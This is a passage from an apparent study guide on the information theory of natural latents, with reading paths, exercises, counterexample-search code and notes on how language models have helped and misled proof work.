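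Proofs also combine independence statements without using a graph. A short list of rules for doing this became standard through Pearl's work on Bayes nets. In the table, X ⊥ Y means X and Y are independent.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Error of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y,W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given Z | No larger |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y,W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given W and Z | No larger |
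| Contraction | X ⊥ Y given Z; X ⊥ W given Y and Z | X ⊥ (Y,W) given Z | The sum of the two errors |
| Intersection | X ⊥ Y given W and Z; X ⊥ W given Y and Z | X ⊥ (Y,W) given Z | No useful bound |

The first three rows follow from the chain rule

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z)

and the fact that neither term on the right is negative.

The trouble comes from the intersection rule, which is valid for exact independence if every combination of Y and W is possible. If X is the latent Λ, Y and W are the two observables, and Z is left out, the rule's premises are the two stochastic redundancy conditions, and its conclusion is that the latent carries no information about the observables. This also shows why the gas has no exact natural latent.

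The intersection rule fails once small errors are allowed. Let X1 be a fair bit, let X2 be a copy that is wrong one time in a million, and let Λ = X1. Every combination of the observables is possible, and the redundancy errors are 0 and 0.00002 bits, but Λ carries a full bit of information about them. Approximate natural latents exist only because the rule fails in this way, so a proof about them that uses it is almost certainly wrong.

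Judea Pearl's *Causality* (second edition, 2009) lists the rules in section 1.1.5 and covers Bayes nets and d-separation in section 1.2. Readers can ignore the rest, which is about causes. *Probabilistic Graphical Models* by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman (2009) is slower and has more exercises. Sections 2.1.4 and 3.1–3.4 are enough. Section 3.4 covers finding graphs for a given distribution, which is closest to how natural-latent proofs use graphs. Section 8.5 covers the distribution closest to P among those that factor over a graph. Both books state the rules for exact independence, so working out the last column of the table is a good exercise.

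### Information diagrams and negative regions

An information diagram looks like a Venn diagram. Each circle is the entropy of a variable, and the overlap of two circles is their mutual information. With three variables, the region in the middle is

I(X;Y;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z)

and it can be negative. A newcomer who treats the regions as areas will conclude that conditioning can only reduce mutual information, or that two regions which add up to zero must both be empty.

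The two coins and the record of whether they match are the standard counterexample, usually called XOR. The overlap of each pair of circles is zero, the sum of an outer part of 1 bit (the pair's mutual information given the third variable) and a middle part of −1 bit. The three outer parts and the middle add up to 2 bits, the entropy of two coins.

For a latent and two observables, the three outer parts are the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors. Adding up the regions that Λ shares with the observables gives

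I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;Λ|X2) + I(X2;Λ|X1)

So a natural latent carries roughly as much information about the observables as they share with each other. For the hidden coin with two copies that are each wrong 10% of the time, the right side is 0.320 − 0 + 0.211 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits.

James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Information Trimming*, show how to use a diagram safely. Let W be the coarsest function of X that keeps all of X's information about Y, and let Z be the coarsest function of Y that keeps all of Y's information about X. They prove that W and Z share exactly as much information as X and Y do. One step starts from I(X;Y|W) = 0, which the diagram splits into two regions:

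I(X;Y;Z|W) + I(X;Y|W,Z) = 0

The second region is a conditional mutual information, so it can't be negative. The first region might be negative, but I(X;Z|W) is the sum of the first region and I(X;Z|W,Y), which is zero because Z is a function of Y. The first region therefore equals I(X;Z|W), which is also non-negative, so both regions are zero.

Trimming is a useful first step in looking for a natural latent, because any latent built from the trimmed variables W and Z has the same errors for the original observables. In the paper's example, X and Y have three values each, while W and Z have two. Trimming reduces the joint entropy from 3 bits to 1.5 and leaves the mutual information at 0.123 bits.

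Chapter 3 of Raymond Yeung's *Information Theory and Network Coding* (2008) is the standard treatment of information diagrams, and section 3.4 covers negative regions. Chapter 14 explains how a computer can prove many entropy inequalities by linear programming. This method can easily prove the four-variable inequality in the entropy proof of the main theorem, so checking one's own lemmas with it takes little effort.

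### Common information

Suppose Alice sees X1 and Bob sees X2. Usually, they cannot each extract a variable that they agree on and that contains all the mutual information between X1 and X2.

Peter Gács and János Körner studied this question in 1973. Their *common information* K is the largest entropy of any variable that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. That variable is the block label from the exact case. Write C for Aaron Wyner's measure from 1975, the least that an exactly mediating latent can carry. In general,

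K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C

Two fair bits that differ with probability 0.01 have 0.919 bits of mutual information. All four combinations are possible, so there is only one block and K = 0. Wyner's measure is 0.990 bits, and the latent that achieves it is a hidden fair coin that each bit copies with an error rate of about 0.5%.

Even though K = 0, X1 is itself a deterministic natural latent with an error of only 0.081 bits. It mediates exactly and is a function of itself, so the only error is the uncertainty that X2 leaves about it. The hidden coin is slightly better by the usual definition, because each observable leaves 0.046 bits of uncertainty about it, although its errors have a larger sum.

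The two classical measures correspond to the two conditions on a natural latent. The block label satisfies redundancy exactly, so its only error is in mediation and equals I(X1;X2) − K. Wyner's latent satisfies mediation exactly, so its only errors are in stochastic redundancy, and by the equation from the diagram they add up to C − I(X1;X2). For these two bits, the block label's mediation error is 0.919 bits, and the redundancy errors of Wyner's latent total 0.070 bits.

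An exact natural latent exists when K equals the mutual information, and in that case C equals it too. If the observables are dependent, an exact natural latent therefore requires K to be positive, which takes at least two blocks. Ruling out a few combinations of values doesn't guarantee a second block. In the trimmed example from James and colleagues, one of the four combinations is impossible, but the other three still link all the values into a single block. They remark that, in general, no random variable captures just the mutual information.

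Collecting more pairs doesn't help either. A thousand independent pairs of these bits share 919 bits, but K is still zero. Gács and Körner proved that even if Alice and Bob may disagree with a probability that shrinks to zero, the number of bits per pair that they can extract and agree on also goes to zero. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that if each of them computes a single fair bit from any number of such pairs, their answers differ at least 1% of the time, which is the rate they get by each reading their own bit from the first pair. For the coin of unknown bias, more flips do help, because every flip depends on the same bias.

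When two observables nearly determine each other, redundancy is almost automatic. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, shows that for any function Λ of the two observables,

H(Λ|X1) = H(X2|X1) − H(X2|X1,Λ) ≤ H(X2|X1)

and the same with the observables swapped. For the two bits, every such function has redundancy errors of at most 0.081 bits. The record of whether they match passes this test, yet it is useless as a natural latent because it leaves a mediation error of one bit. So a low redundancy error is weak evidence by itself, and one should always check mediation as well.

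Chapter 14 of *Network Information Theory* by Abbas El Gamal and Young-Han Kim (2011) covers both measures together. Gács and Körner's *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information* is hard to read without some practice in coding theorems.

### Continuous latents and rounding

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the bias of a die as its main example and says that 1,000 rolls determine it "to reasonable precision". A newcomer who leaves out that qualification will write H(Λ|X) ≤ ε for a latent whose conditional entropy is infinite. A script may hide the mistake, because a computer stores the bias on a finite grid, so the entropy it computes is finite and depends on the size of the grid.

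Take the coin of unknown bias and its two batches of 1,000 flips. H(Λ|X1) is infinite for the exact bias, but rounding to bins of width w makes it finite. When the bins are much narrower than the uncertainty that one batch leaves,

H(Λ|X1) ≈ log(1/w) − 4.38

where 4.38 bits is the information that one batch gives about the bias. Each halving of the width then adds one bit of error. When the bins are wide, a batch leaves doubt only if the bias is close to the boundary between two bins, and the error is roughly proportional to the number of boundaries.

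| Bin width | Bits in the rounded bias | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 5.6 | Almost 0 |

The two batches share 3.88 bits of information. Rounding the bias into two bins leaves most of this unexplained, while using a thousand bins explains all of it but adds more than five bits that can't be determined from either batch. Sixteen equal bins are close to the best compromise, with a redundancy error of 0.51 bits and a mediation error of 0.54 bits.

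Longer batches don't reduce the errors of the best compromise. With four times as many flips and bins half as wide, both errors stay at about half a bit while the shared information grows by one bit, so the errors shrink only relative to the information the latent explains. If the bin width stays fixed, the redundancy error shrinks but the mediation error grows, because the batches share increasingly fine details of the bias.

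Every result about a rounded latent should therefore include the bin width and both errors. Sections 10.1–10.3 of Cover and Thomas introduce rate distortion theory, which covers how many bits it takes to describe a number to a given accuracy. It may be a better basis for continuous latents than conditional entropy, because it doesn't penalize an error in the hundredth digit.

### Constrained optimization

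Several attempts to prove theorems about natural latents start with the question of what the best possible latent looks like. The next step is to "take the first-order conditions", which a reader who has not studied constrained optimization cannot follow.

Suppose someone has to spread a total probability of 1 over three routes with costs 3, 3 and 5, so as to make the average cost as small as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the constraints by prices. Let ν be the price for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, and let μ be a separate price for each route's constraint that its probability can't be negative. At the optimum, each route satisfies

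cost = ν + μ

with μ at least zero. Here ν is 3, and μ is 0 for the first two routes and 2 for the third. *Complementary slackness* is the rule that for each route, either μ or the probability is zero. So for every route in use, one can drop μ from the equation.

For a latent, the unknowns are the probabilities P[λ|x1,x2], which must be non-negative and add up to 1 for each pair of observed values. The second stage of the withdrawn proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* minimizes a weighted sum of the three errors. Let the weights be a for mediation, b for I(X1;Λ|X2) and c for I(X2;Λ|X1). The derivative of each error turns out to be the log-ratio whose average is that error, so wherever P[λ|x1,x2] is positive,

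a log ( P[x1,x2|λ] / (P[x1|λ]P[x2|λ]) )
+ b log ( P[λ|x1,x2] / P[λ|x2] )
+ c log ( P[λ|x1,x2] / P[λ|x1] ) = ν(x1,x2)

Now suppose the latent depends on X1 alone, which makes the third logarithm zero. Take two values λ and λ' that are both possible for the same x1, and subtract one equation from the other. This removes ν and leaves

a log ( P[x2|λ] / P[x2|λ'] ) + b log ( P[λ|x2] / P[λ'|x2] )
= b log ( P[λ|x1] / P[λ'|x1] )

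The right side doesn't involve x2, so if every combination of the observables is possible, the left side must be the same for every x2. By Bayes' rule, the two logarithms on the left differ only by a constant. The ratio P[x2|λ]/P[x2|λ'] is therefore the same for every x2, and it equals 1 because both distributions sum to 1. Since λ and λ' predict X2 identically, merging them makes no error worse. After all such mergers, each x1 allows only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X1.

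The algebra is correct, but it needs a or b to be positive. The post starts with a latent for which no error can be reduced without increasing another (a *Pareto optimum*) and concludes that it minimizes some weighted sum of the errors. That inference is valid because the achievable errors form a convex set. Flipping an independent coin to choose between two latents, and recording the coin in the new latent, averages their errors. But the theorem that supplies the weights allows some of them to be zero. If all the weight falls on the redundancy error that is already zero, the equation above reduces to 0 = 0.

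This happens when X1 is a fair coin and X2 and Λ are copies of it that are each independently wrong 10% of the time. The error I(X2;Λ|X1) is zero and the other two are 0.211 bits each. Mrs. Gerber's lemma, an inequality of Wyner and Jacob Ziv, implies that no latent can lower either nonzero error without raising another. But X2 is heads with probability 82% given one value of Λ and 18% given the other, so the two values can't be merged. The post's claim that every Pareto optimum of this kind reduces to a deterministic latent is therefore false, which is a separate problem from the mistake about resampling. Lorell's August 2026 proof still establishes the theorem.

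First-order conditions also don't distinguish a minimum from other flat points. Doing so requires second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Harwood and Gillen used a symbolic program to compute the Hessian for the constant latent in one family of distributions. The constant latent was a local minimum when the observables were weakly related, below a certain threshold. In their numerical results, the best stochastic latent stopped beating the best deterministic one at the same threshold.

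For two fair bits one can find the threshold by hand. The three stochastic errors add up to

I(X1;X2) + 3 I(X1,X2;Λ) − 2 I(X1;Λ) − 2 I(X2;Λ)

A constant latent can be modified to carry a very faint signal that shifts a little probability between "both heads" and "both tails". This change lowers the total if the bits disagree less than 25% of the time and raises it if they disagree more often.

*Convex Optimization* by Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe (2004) is free online and covers Pareto optima and weighted sums in section 4.7 and complementary slackness in section 5.5. Its strongest theorems apply only to convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum. The two stochastic redundancy errors are convex functions of the latent's probabilities, but the mediation error is not, so a numerical search has to start from many different points.

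### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has the same aim as the theory of natural latents, which is to find when two agents must arrive at the same concepts. Unlike a natural latent, which is a single variable, a condensation is a collection of latents, with up to one for each subset of the observables. Each latent contributes only to the observables in its subset, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it exactly.

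A collection's score for a group of observables is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to at least one observable in the group, each conditioned on the latents whose larger subsets contain its own. This score is never less than the entropy of the group. A collection is a perfect condensation if the two are equal for every group.

With two observables, the excess scores are familiar. Let the shared latent be Λ, and let X1 and X2 serve as their own private latents. The excess for X1 alone is

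H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) − H(X1) = H(Λ|X1)

which is a deterministic redundancy error. The excess for the pair is I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2), the mediation error plus a term no larger than a redundancy error. For the two bits that differ 1% of the time, with Λ = X1, the excess is zero for X1, 0.081 bits for X2 and zero for the pair.

Gillen and Chiang relate natural latents to condensations for any number of observables. A natural latent with error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε, by the construction just used. In the other direction, an approximate condensation gives a weak natural latent for any group of observables, formed by collecting every latent that contributes to more than one of them. One can recover a weak natural latent from all but one of the observables, but not necessarily from a single one. It becomes an ordinary natural latent if the observables in the group share almost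 nothing beyond what all of them have in common.

The main example has 36 points in a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model that generates the points one after another, each depending on all the earlier ones, scores perfectly for the first point but very badly for the last, which depends on the other 35. A model with latents for the centres of the groups and clusters does much better on most sets of points. It isn't perfect, because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

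The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the one for perfect condensations. In the general version, if each of two agents combines its latent for a subset with its latents for all larger subsets containing that subset, each agent's combination is a function of the other's. The two agents' latents for the subset alone need not match one to one.

Perfect condensation is demanding because each observable must determine every latent that contributes to it. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat relaxes this by allowing several observables to determine a latent together. One example uses a set of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice. Many sums together reveal a die's bias, though no single sum does. Continuous biases need rounding first, as in the coin example. Eisenstat calls the example somewhat artificial, admits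 that the definition involves many arbitrary choices, and would like to know how the definition relates to the scores.

Condensation needs only a little source coding. Harwood's *Condensation* (2026), a close reading of the definitions in Eisenstat's paper, requires basic familiarity with entropy. Harwood says some knowledge of coding helps with intuition but isn't essential. The main idea is a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The best such code has an average length at least equal to the entropy and less than one bit above it. A thousand pairs of the 1% bits, for example, take about 1,081 bits to store instead of 2,000. Sections 5.1–5.4 of Cover and Thomas, about a dozen pages, prove these bounds.

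Abram Demski's 2025 review, also called *Condensation*, explains what Eisenstat changes by starting from Shannon's problem, in which one has to encode everything. A condensation instead has to serve someone who may need only some of the observables. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the relation between latents and observables to a library's card catalogue, which tells a reader which books to fetch for a given purpose. In this comparison, an excess score is the number of unnecessary bits in the books one has to fetch.

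## An order of study, with tests of readiness

The recommended chapters come to about 65 pages of Cover and Thomas and 75 of Polyanskiy and Wu, plus a few dozen pages from other books. A programmer, a physicist and a statistician should each read them in a different order, and none of the three needs to read every chapter.

### What alignment researchers recommend

There seems to be no published reading list for this subject. The closest is Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021), which covers alignment theory as a whole and predates natural latents. Wentworth favours breadth over depth, because a first exposure or two to a field is enough to know what to look up later. He knows of no really good source on information theory, but suggests a set of MIT lectures and uses Cover and Thomas as a reference, mainly for its chapters on betting and investment, which natural-latent proofs never use. He also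 advises putting down any information theory book that requires working through a lot of analysis. This is sensible for a beginner but would rule out Le Cam and some of Polyanskiy and Wu.

When a LessWrong reader asked for an information theory textbook, the answer was also Cover and Thomas. Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 reading list also includes the book and singles out chapter 2. Her list is for the learning-theoretic agenda, a separate research programme on the mathematics of learning agents, so it mostly covers subjects such as computational complexity and reinforcement learning. It does not cover f-divergences or the comparison of experiments.

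Dovetail, the group behind the project in which Gillen and Harwood found the resampling mistake, runs ten-week fellowships. According to *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, people take about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research. That is 120 to 240 hours at half to full time, but agent foundations is a much wider subject than error bounds. Dovetail's *Research Fellowship (2026)* includes theorems in information theory among its possible projects.

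### Reading books through or looking things up

Natural-latent proofs suit people who prefer to learn each tool when they need it, because the proofs are short and most lines use a single named fact, such as the chain rule. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* recommends reading some concrete alignment results, if only to find out what mathematics they require. For this subject, that means trying the three-line entropy proof early and going back to the textbook for whatever is unclear.

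Researchers can't look up a problem they don't know about. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell tried to justify an approximation that turned out to be invalid by citing a correct inequality, which shows that the Hellinger distance goes to zero when the KL divergence does. But the approximation needed the *ratio* of the probabilities to go to one. Someone who had worked through examples of KL divergence with very small probabilities would have been more likely to notice the difference.

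Practice also matters for finding proofs. Gillen and Harwood started their project to get experience with natural-latent proofs, and they worked on the published argument for about 20 hours before finding the flaw. They later failed to prove a lower bound on the stochastic errors, but thought the approach might work for someone more comfortable manipulating information-theoretic inequalities.

The best compromise is to read all of chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas and do the exercises. Chapter 7 of Polyanskiy and Wu is also worth reading in full for anyone who plans to prove new bounds. Readers can leave everything else until they need it for a proof.

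### Three reading paths

The hours in these tables are rough estimates and include the exercises. Section numbers for Cover and Thomas refer to the second edition, and those for Polyanskiy and Wu refer to the free draft.

**For a programmer with basic probability** (about 110 hours)

| Stage | Read | Exercises | Hours (estimate) | Move on when you can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantities | Cover and Thomas 2.1–2.5 | Write functions that compute entropy, mutual information and KL divergence from a table of probabilities | 20 | Find by hand the three stochastic errors of a hidden coin with two copies that are each wrong 20% of the time |
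| 2. Proofs | Cover and Thomas 2.6–2.10, 4.4 | Cover up the reasons in each chain of inequalities and supply them | 30 | Prove the two-observable theorem from entropies, unaided |
| 3. Graphs | Koller and Friedman 2.1.4, 3.1–3.4 | Polyanskiy and Wu, Exercises I.26–I.30 | 20 | Prove the Frankenstein rule and give two graphs to which it doesn't apply |
| 4. Numerical search | The code below | Add the deterministic errors to it | 10 | Write a search that finds a counterexample to the resampling claim by itself |
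| 5. Other divergences | Polyanskiy and Wu 7.1–7.6, with sums in place of integrals | Prove Pinsker's inequality for two coins | 30 | Find the faulty step in the 2025 resampling argument and explain it with two numbers |

**For a mathematician or physicist new to information theory** (about 85 hours)

| Stage | Read | Exercises | Hours (estimate) | Move on when you can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identities | Cover and Thomas, chapter 2 | Find examples showing that neither constant in the main theorem can be lower | 12 | Prove the two-observable theorem from entropies, unaided |
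| 2. Kernels and graphs | Polyanskiy and Wu 2.1–2.2, 2.4–2.5, 3.1–3.2, 3.4–3.6 | Exercises I.26–I.30 | 20 | Prove the same theorem by graphs, including the step that removes the observables |
| 3. Continuous latents | Cover and Thomas 8.1, 8.3–8.6, 10.1–10.3 | Redo the gas with one chunk three times as large as the other | 12 | Explain why larger chunks don't reduce the half-bit redundancy error |
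| 4. Other divergences | Polyanskiy and Wu 4.1–4.3, 4.5, 7.1–7.6, 7.8 | Reconstruct the JS proof about resampling from its list of bounds | 25 | Find how unequal two probabilities must be for the 2025 approximation to be wrong by a factor of ten |
| 5. Optimization | Boyd and Vandenberghe 4.7, 5.5 | Derive the first-order conditions for a latent | 15 | Prove the exact case of an open problem, described below |

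**For a statistician** (about 70 hours)

| Stage | Read | Exercises | Hours (estimate) | Move on when you can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identities | Cover and Thomas, chapter 2 and 11.7–11.8 | Restate mediation and redundancy in terms of sufficient statistics | 12 | Prove the two-observable theorem from entropies, unaided |
| 2. Graphs | Pearl 1.1.5, 1.2; Polyanskiy and Wu 3.4 | Work out how errors add up in each rule for combining independences | 10 | Give an approximate natural latent for which the intersection rule fails |
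| 3. Other divergences | Polyanskiy and Wu 7.1–7.6, 28.1, 28.3 | Prove the resampling claim for squared Hellinger distance | 15 | Say exactly why that proof can't be converted to KL divergence |
| 4. Comparing experiments | Tamuz, then van Rooyen, then section 2 of Mariucci | Find both deficiencies for channels that flip a bit with probabilities 0.05 and 0.25 | 25 | Prove the translation theorem in total variation |
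| 5. Writing | Any one natural-latent proof | Write an explanation for someone at stage 1 | 10 | Answer that reader's questions without looking anything up |

The coin with 20% errors has a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of 0.182 bits each. With unequal gas chunks, learning the larger chunk after the smaller adds 1 bit about the temperature, while learning the smaller after the larger adds 0.21 bits. The two channels have deficiencies of 0 and 0.2. The 2025 approximation is wrong by a factor of ten when one tiny probability is about 1.3 billion times the other.

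Readers who already know where the resampling argument goes wrong need a different flawed argument to test themselves on. One such argument is that if two latents each mediate exactly, the pair must also mediate, because the pair gives more information about whatever the observables share. The reader's task is to refute this and then work out which of the other conditions still hold when latents are combined.

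Two latents can each mediate exactly while the pair of them fails to mediate. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins and R an independent fair random bit. One latent is R, and the other records whether R matches the parity of the two coins. Each latent alone is independent of the coins, so it mediates exactly. Together the latents reveal the parity, so the coins have one bit of mutual information given both. Stochastic redundancy fails in a similar way if the second latent instead records whether R matches X2. Only deterministic redundancy carries over to the pair, because the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the two entropies.

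A calculation that Harwood left undone makes a good exercise for any of the three paths. Each of 32 coins has a binary label that gives its bias, and the biases run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it 200 times, then 200 times more. The exercise is to work out how good a latent the label's first digit is, which records whether the bias is above one half. Each batch leaves only about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the digit, but the mediation error is well over one bit, so the first digit alone isn't enough.

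The open problem in the second table comes from *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which asks whether there is always an approximately deterministic "maximal redund", meaning a redundant latent that contains all the information about the observables that any other redundant latent contains. In the exact case, the block label is a maximal redund. If a latent is exactly redundant, its distribution given both observables can't change when only one of them changes, so it is the same throughout a block. A good follow-up is to find where this argument fails when each redundancy error is small but nonzero.

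Writing an explanation is a harder test than it sounds. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* recommends the exercise because it shows people the limits of their understanding, although a good explainer takes a long time to write.

### Searching for counterexamples

A small numerical search can often refute a false lemma before anyone tries to prove it. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and a latent fits in a three-dimensional array, with one entry for each combination of values. Summing over an axis removes the corresponding variable. This program computes the three stochastic errors and tests the withdrawn claim that resampling multiplies the larger redundancy error by at most 9.

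```python
import numpy as np

def kl(p, q):                        # KL divergence in bits
    q = np.broadcast_to(q, p.shape)
    m = p > 0
    return np.sum(p[m] * np.log2(p[m] / q[m]))

def errors(P):                       # P[i,j,k] = P(X1=i, X2=j, latent=k)
    s = lambda *ax: P.sum(axis=ax, keepdims=True)
    return (kl(P, s(1) * s(0) / s(0, 1)),     # mediation
            kl(P, s(2) * s(1) / s(1, 2)),     # redundancy, given X1
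            kl(P, s(2) * s(0) / s(0, 2)))     # redundancy, given X2

def resample(P):                     # redraw the latent given X1
    s = lambda *ax: P.sum(axis=ax, keepdims=True)
    return s(2) * s(1) / s(1, 2)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
worst = 0
for _ in range(1_000_000):
    P = 10 ** rng.uniform(-12, 0, (2, 2, 2))
    P /= P.sum()
    old = max(errors(P)[1:])
    if old > 1e-12:                  # below this, rounding dominates
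        worst = max(worst, errors(resample(P))[2] / old)
print(worst)
```

A program like this should be tested on cases with known answers before it is trusted. For example, the hidden coin with 10% errors should give 0, 0.211 and 0.211.

The line that draws the probabilities matters most. In the two-coin counterexample, the new error exceeds 9 times the old error only when the coins disagree less often than about once in 48,000 flips. If we drew the eight probabilities uniformly from all sets that add up to 1, the chance of such close agreement would be about 6 in a billion billion. Drawing the exponents at random instead makes tiny probabilities common, so a million draws should be enough to find violations.

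Gradient descent is more efficient for larger arrays. The reader can give each entry a free number, exponentiate these numbers and divide the results by their sum to get a distribution, then adjust the free numbers step by step to increase the ratio of the new error to the old. The search should start from many points because it can get stuck at a local maximum.

Under Lorell's October 2025 proof for JS divergence, a reader posted code for both kinds of search. Claude had written it, and the reader admitted to not having read it. The random checks passed. The first gradient search soon produced "not a number" at every step when testing one of the bounds, and then crashed. The revised version has several problems that are worth learning to spot:

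- It replaces every probability below 10^(−10) with 10^(−10). When Wentworth and Lorell strengthened Gillen and Harwood's counterexample to the older claim, they used probabilities near 10^(−90), which a search with this floor could never reach.
- It counts a violation only if the bound fails by more than a millionth. With a copying error of one in a trillion, the two-coin example breaks the older claim by a factor of more than two, but the excess is only about 6 trillionths of a bit. Comparing ratios avoids this problem.
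- If every run fails, it reports that it found no counterexample.

None of this casts doubt on Lorell's theorem, which has a short proof. The reader also ran the same kind of check on the older, false claim, and Claude reported counterexamples both in the original conversation and in a new one. This extra check is worth copying, because a search that can't refute a claim known to be false provides no evidence for one that might be true.

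A violation needs checking too. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he considered that the theorem might be wrong. He and Harwood switched to a program with adjustable precision, found that it sometimes lost precision without warning, and switched again. The most convincing check is to replace the numbers with symbols and take a limit, as Wentworth and Lorell did to confirm that the ratio had no upper bound.

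### What a failed search doesn't show

No finite factor makes the resampling claim true, although Wentworth and Lorell had numerical support for it when they published it. Their search suggested a true factor of about 8, close to the 9 they thought they had proved. They attributed the irregular points in their plot to an optimizer that sometimes missed the maximum. The ratio grows so slowly as the probabilities shrink that a search over ordinary probabilities seems to reach a ceiling.

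The search for the factor relating stochastic and deterministic latents had a different problem. Gillen and Harwood found a ratio of 1.82 for observables with two values each. With three values each, many hours of computing gave credible ratios only up to about 1.79. But any two-valued observable is also a three-valued one whose third value has probability zero, so the true maximum for three values can't be smaller than for two. This check needs no further computing, and it shows that the second search missed at least one better case.

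The true factor is larger still. In the discussion under *Redux*, Lorell's August 2026 post, a contributor gave an example with a ratio above 2, built on a circle of 30 points. A search limited to variables with two or three values would not have found it. When such a search finds no counterexample, that is good evidence against simple mistakes, such as a reversed inequality or a missing term, but weak evidence about extreme probabilities or variables with more values.

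### What language models can do in 2026

In October 2025, while trying to repair the resampling argument, Wentworth and Lorell spent an evening working with a language model and got a proof that KL errors combine for the two redundancy conditions. They called this a small positive update on the usefulness of such models. Lorell had already refuted a more general version of the claim numerically, so they knew which version to try to prove.

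Ten months later, language models produced the proof that everyone in the discussion had failed to find. A proof checked in Lean now puts the factor in Lorell's theorem below 7. For the gas, the theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 7 bits, less than half that of a constant latent.

This was hard to achieve. Another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background and got a claimed proof with a similarly large constant. A further week of trying to formalize it in Lean failed because the model kept finding and repairing flaws, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

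Other areas of mathematics have seen similar progress. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that in July OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem more than 50 years old. The magazine's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a proof that came from a single prompt, but also warns that many AI solutions have been less original than they first appeared.

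Formalization removes much of the need to trust the AI model. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, treats formalization as a game between a mathematician and an AI system. Winning requires code that compiles, contains no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and passes a further machine check. A natural-latent researcher should apply the same standard and also check four things by hand.

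A contributor to the *Redux* discussion used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables. He inspected the formal definitions and was happy with them, but later noticed that the proof covered only weak natural latents, where recovering the latent may require all but one of the observables. He has since added the case he intended.

The reader who independently formalized Lorell's theorem had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. The best protection is to write the statement yourself before the model starts.

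A contributor announced that the factor was down to 698. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the proof and confirmed that it had no gaps, but noticed that 698 applied to an intermediate result. The main theorem in the same files still had a factor of 1771.

Lean can confirm that a bound holds, but not that it is small enough to be useful or that the errors in it are the right ones to measure. You may also learn very little from an AI model's proof. Lorell expects a nearly optimal bound to be much more informative about the problem than a loose one, which may rely on unrelated technicalities.

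All four require someone who can read a statement about conditional entropies and see what it allows, so language models have made the early stages of each reading path more valuable and long practice at finding proofs somewhat less valuable. Language models are also useful as tutors, but the readiness tests are worth doing without their help.

### How much study the programme deserves

The best-known criticisms of the natural abstraction programme date from 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shared Wentworth's hope that humans and machines might converge on the same concepts, but found the mathematics disappointing. One of Wentworth's main theorems concerned the information a distant part of a system provides once certain conserved quantities are known. Soares found that the theorem required infinitely many variables, and he constructed an infinite example whose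 finite approximations behaved differently from the limit. He objected that a theorem meant to explain why people have the concept of a window should hold in the finite case, since there are only finitely many windows.

Natural latents largely answer this objection. Wentworth and Lorell said when introducing them that the framework handled approximation well, and that this had been a major missing piece. The main theorem works with two observables and explicit errors, and its bound is close to the true value for the coin with two batches of 1,000 flips.

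Soares's second objection is harder to answer. Wentworth had another theorem about what follows if a small summary of the data contains everything relevant to a parameter. Soares thought the real mystery was why such a summary would exist. Natural latents raise the same problem. The theorems cover what follows if a natural latent exists, but the claim that most human concepts are natural latents is still a conjecture. Information theory can't settle it without measurements on real data and real models.

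He also complained that Wentworth drew wrong conclusions from shoddy technical work and then enthusiastically built on them. The events of 2025 partly support him. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* called its result foundational for basically all future work on natural latents, and within two months Gillen and Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. In the programme's defence, Wentworth and Lorell had published enough detail for others to find the mistake, accepted the correction within days, and turned out to be right about the theorem. They also criticise their own work, and have called their first paper on natural latents "mediocre".

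Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the same early work, also in 2023. Soares thought their review was better than his own because it was more thorough and located the weak points in the mathematics more precisely.

A more recent objection is that the world contains far more natural latents than anyone cares about, such as one for every obscure species of microbe. The reply was that some latents, such as the common features of cats, are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. This may help to rank them, but a latent that covers very little of the world can still matter a great deal, as a person's own name does to that person.

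The case for the programme is that success would be very useful. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. If the die's bias is natural, then anything in the network that mediates between the rolls must nearly determine the bias, however strange the network's design. Alice would still have to find out which part of the network mediates, because the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

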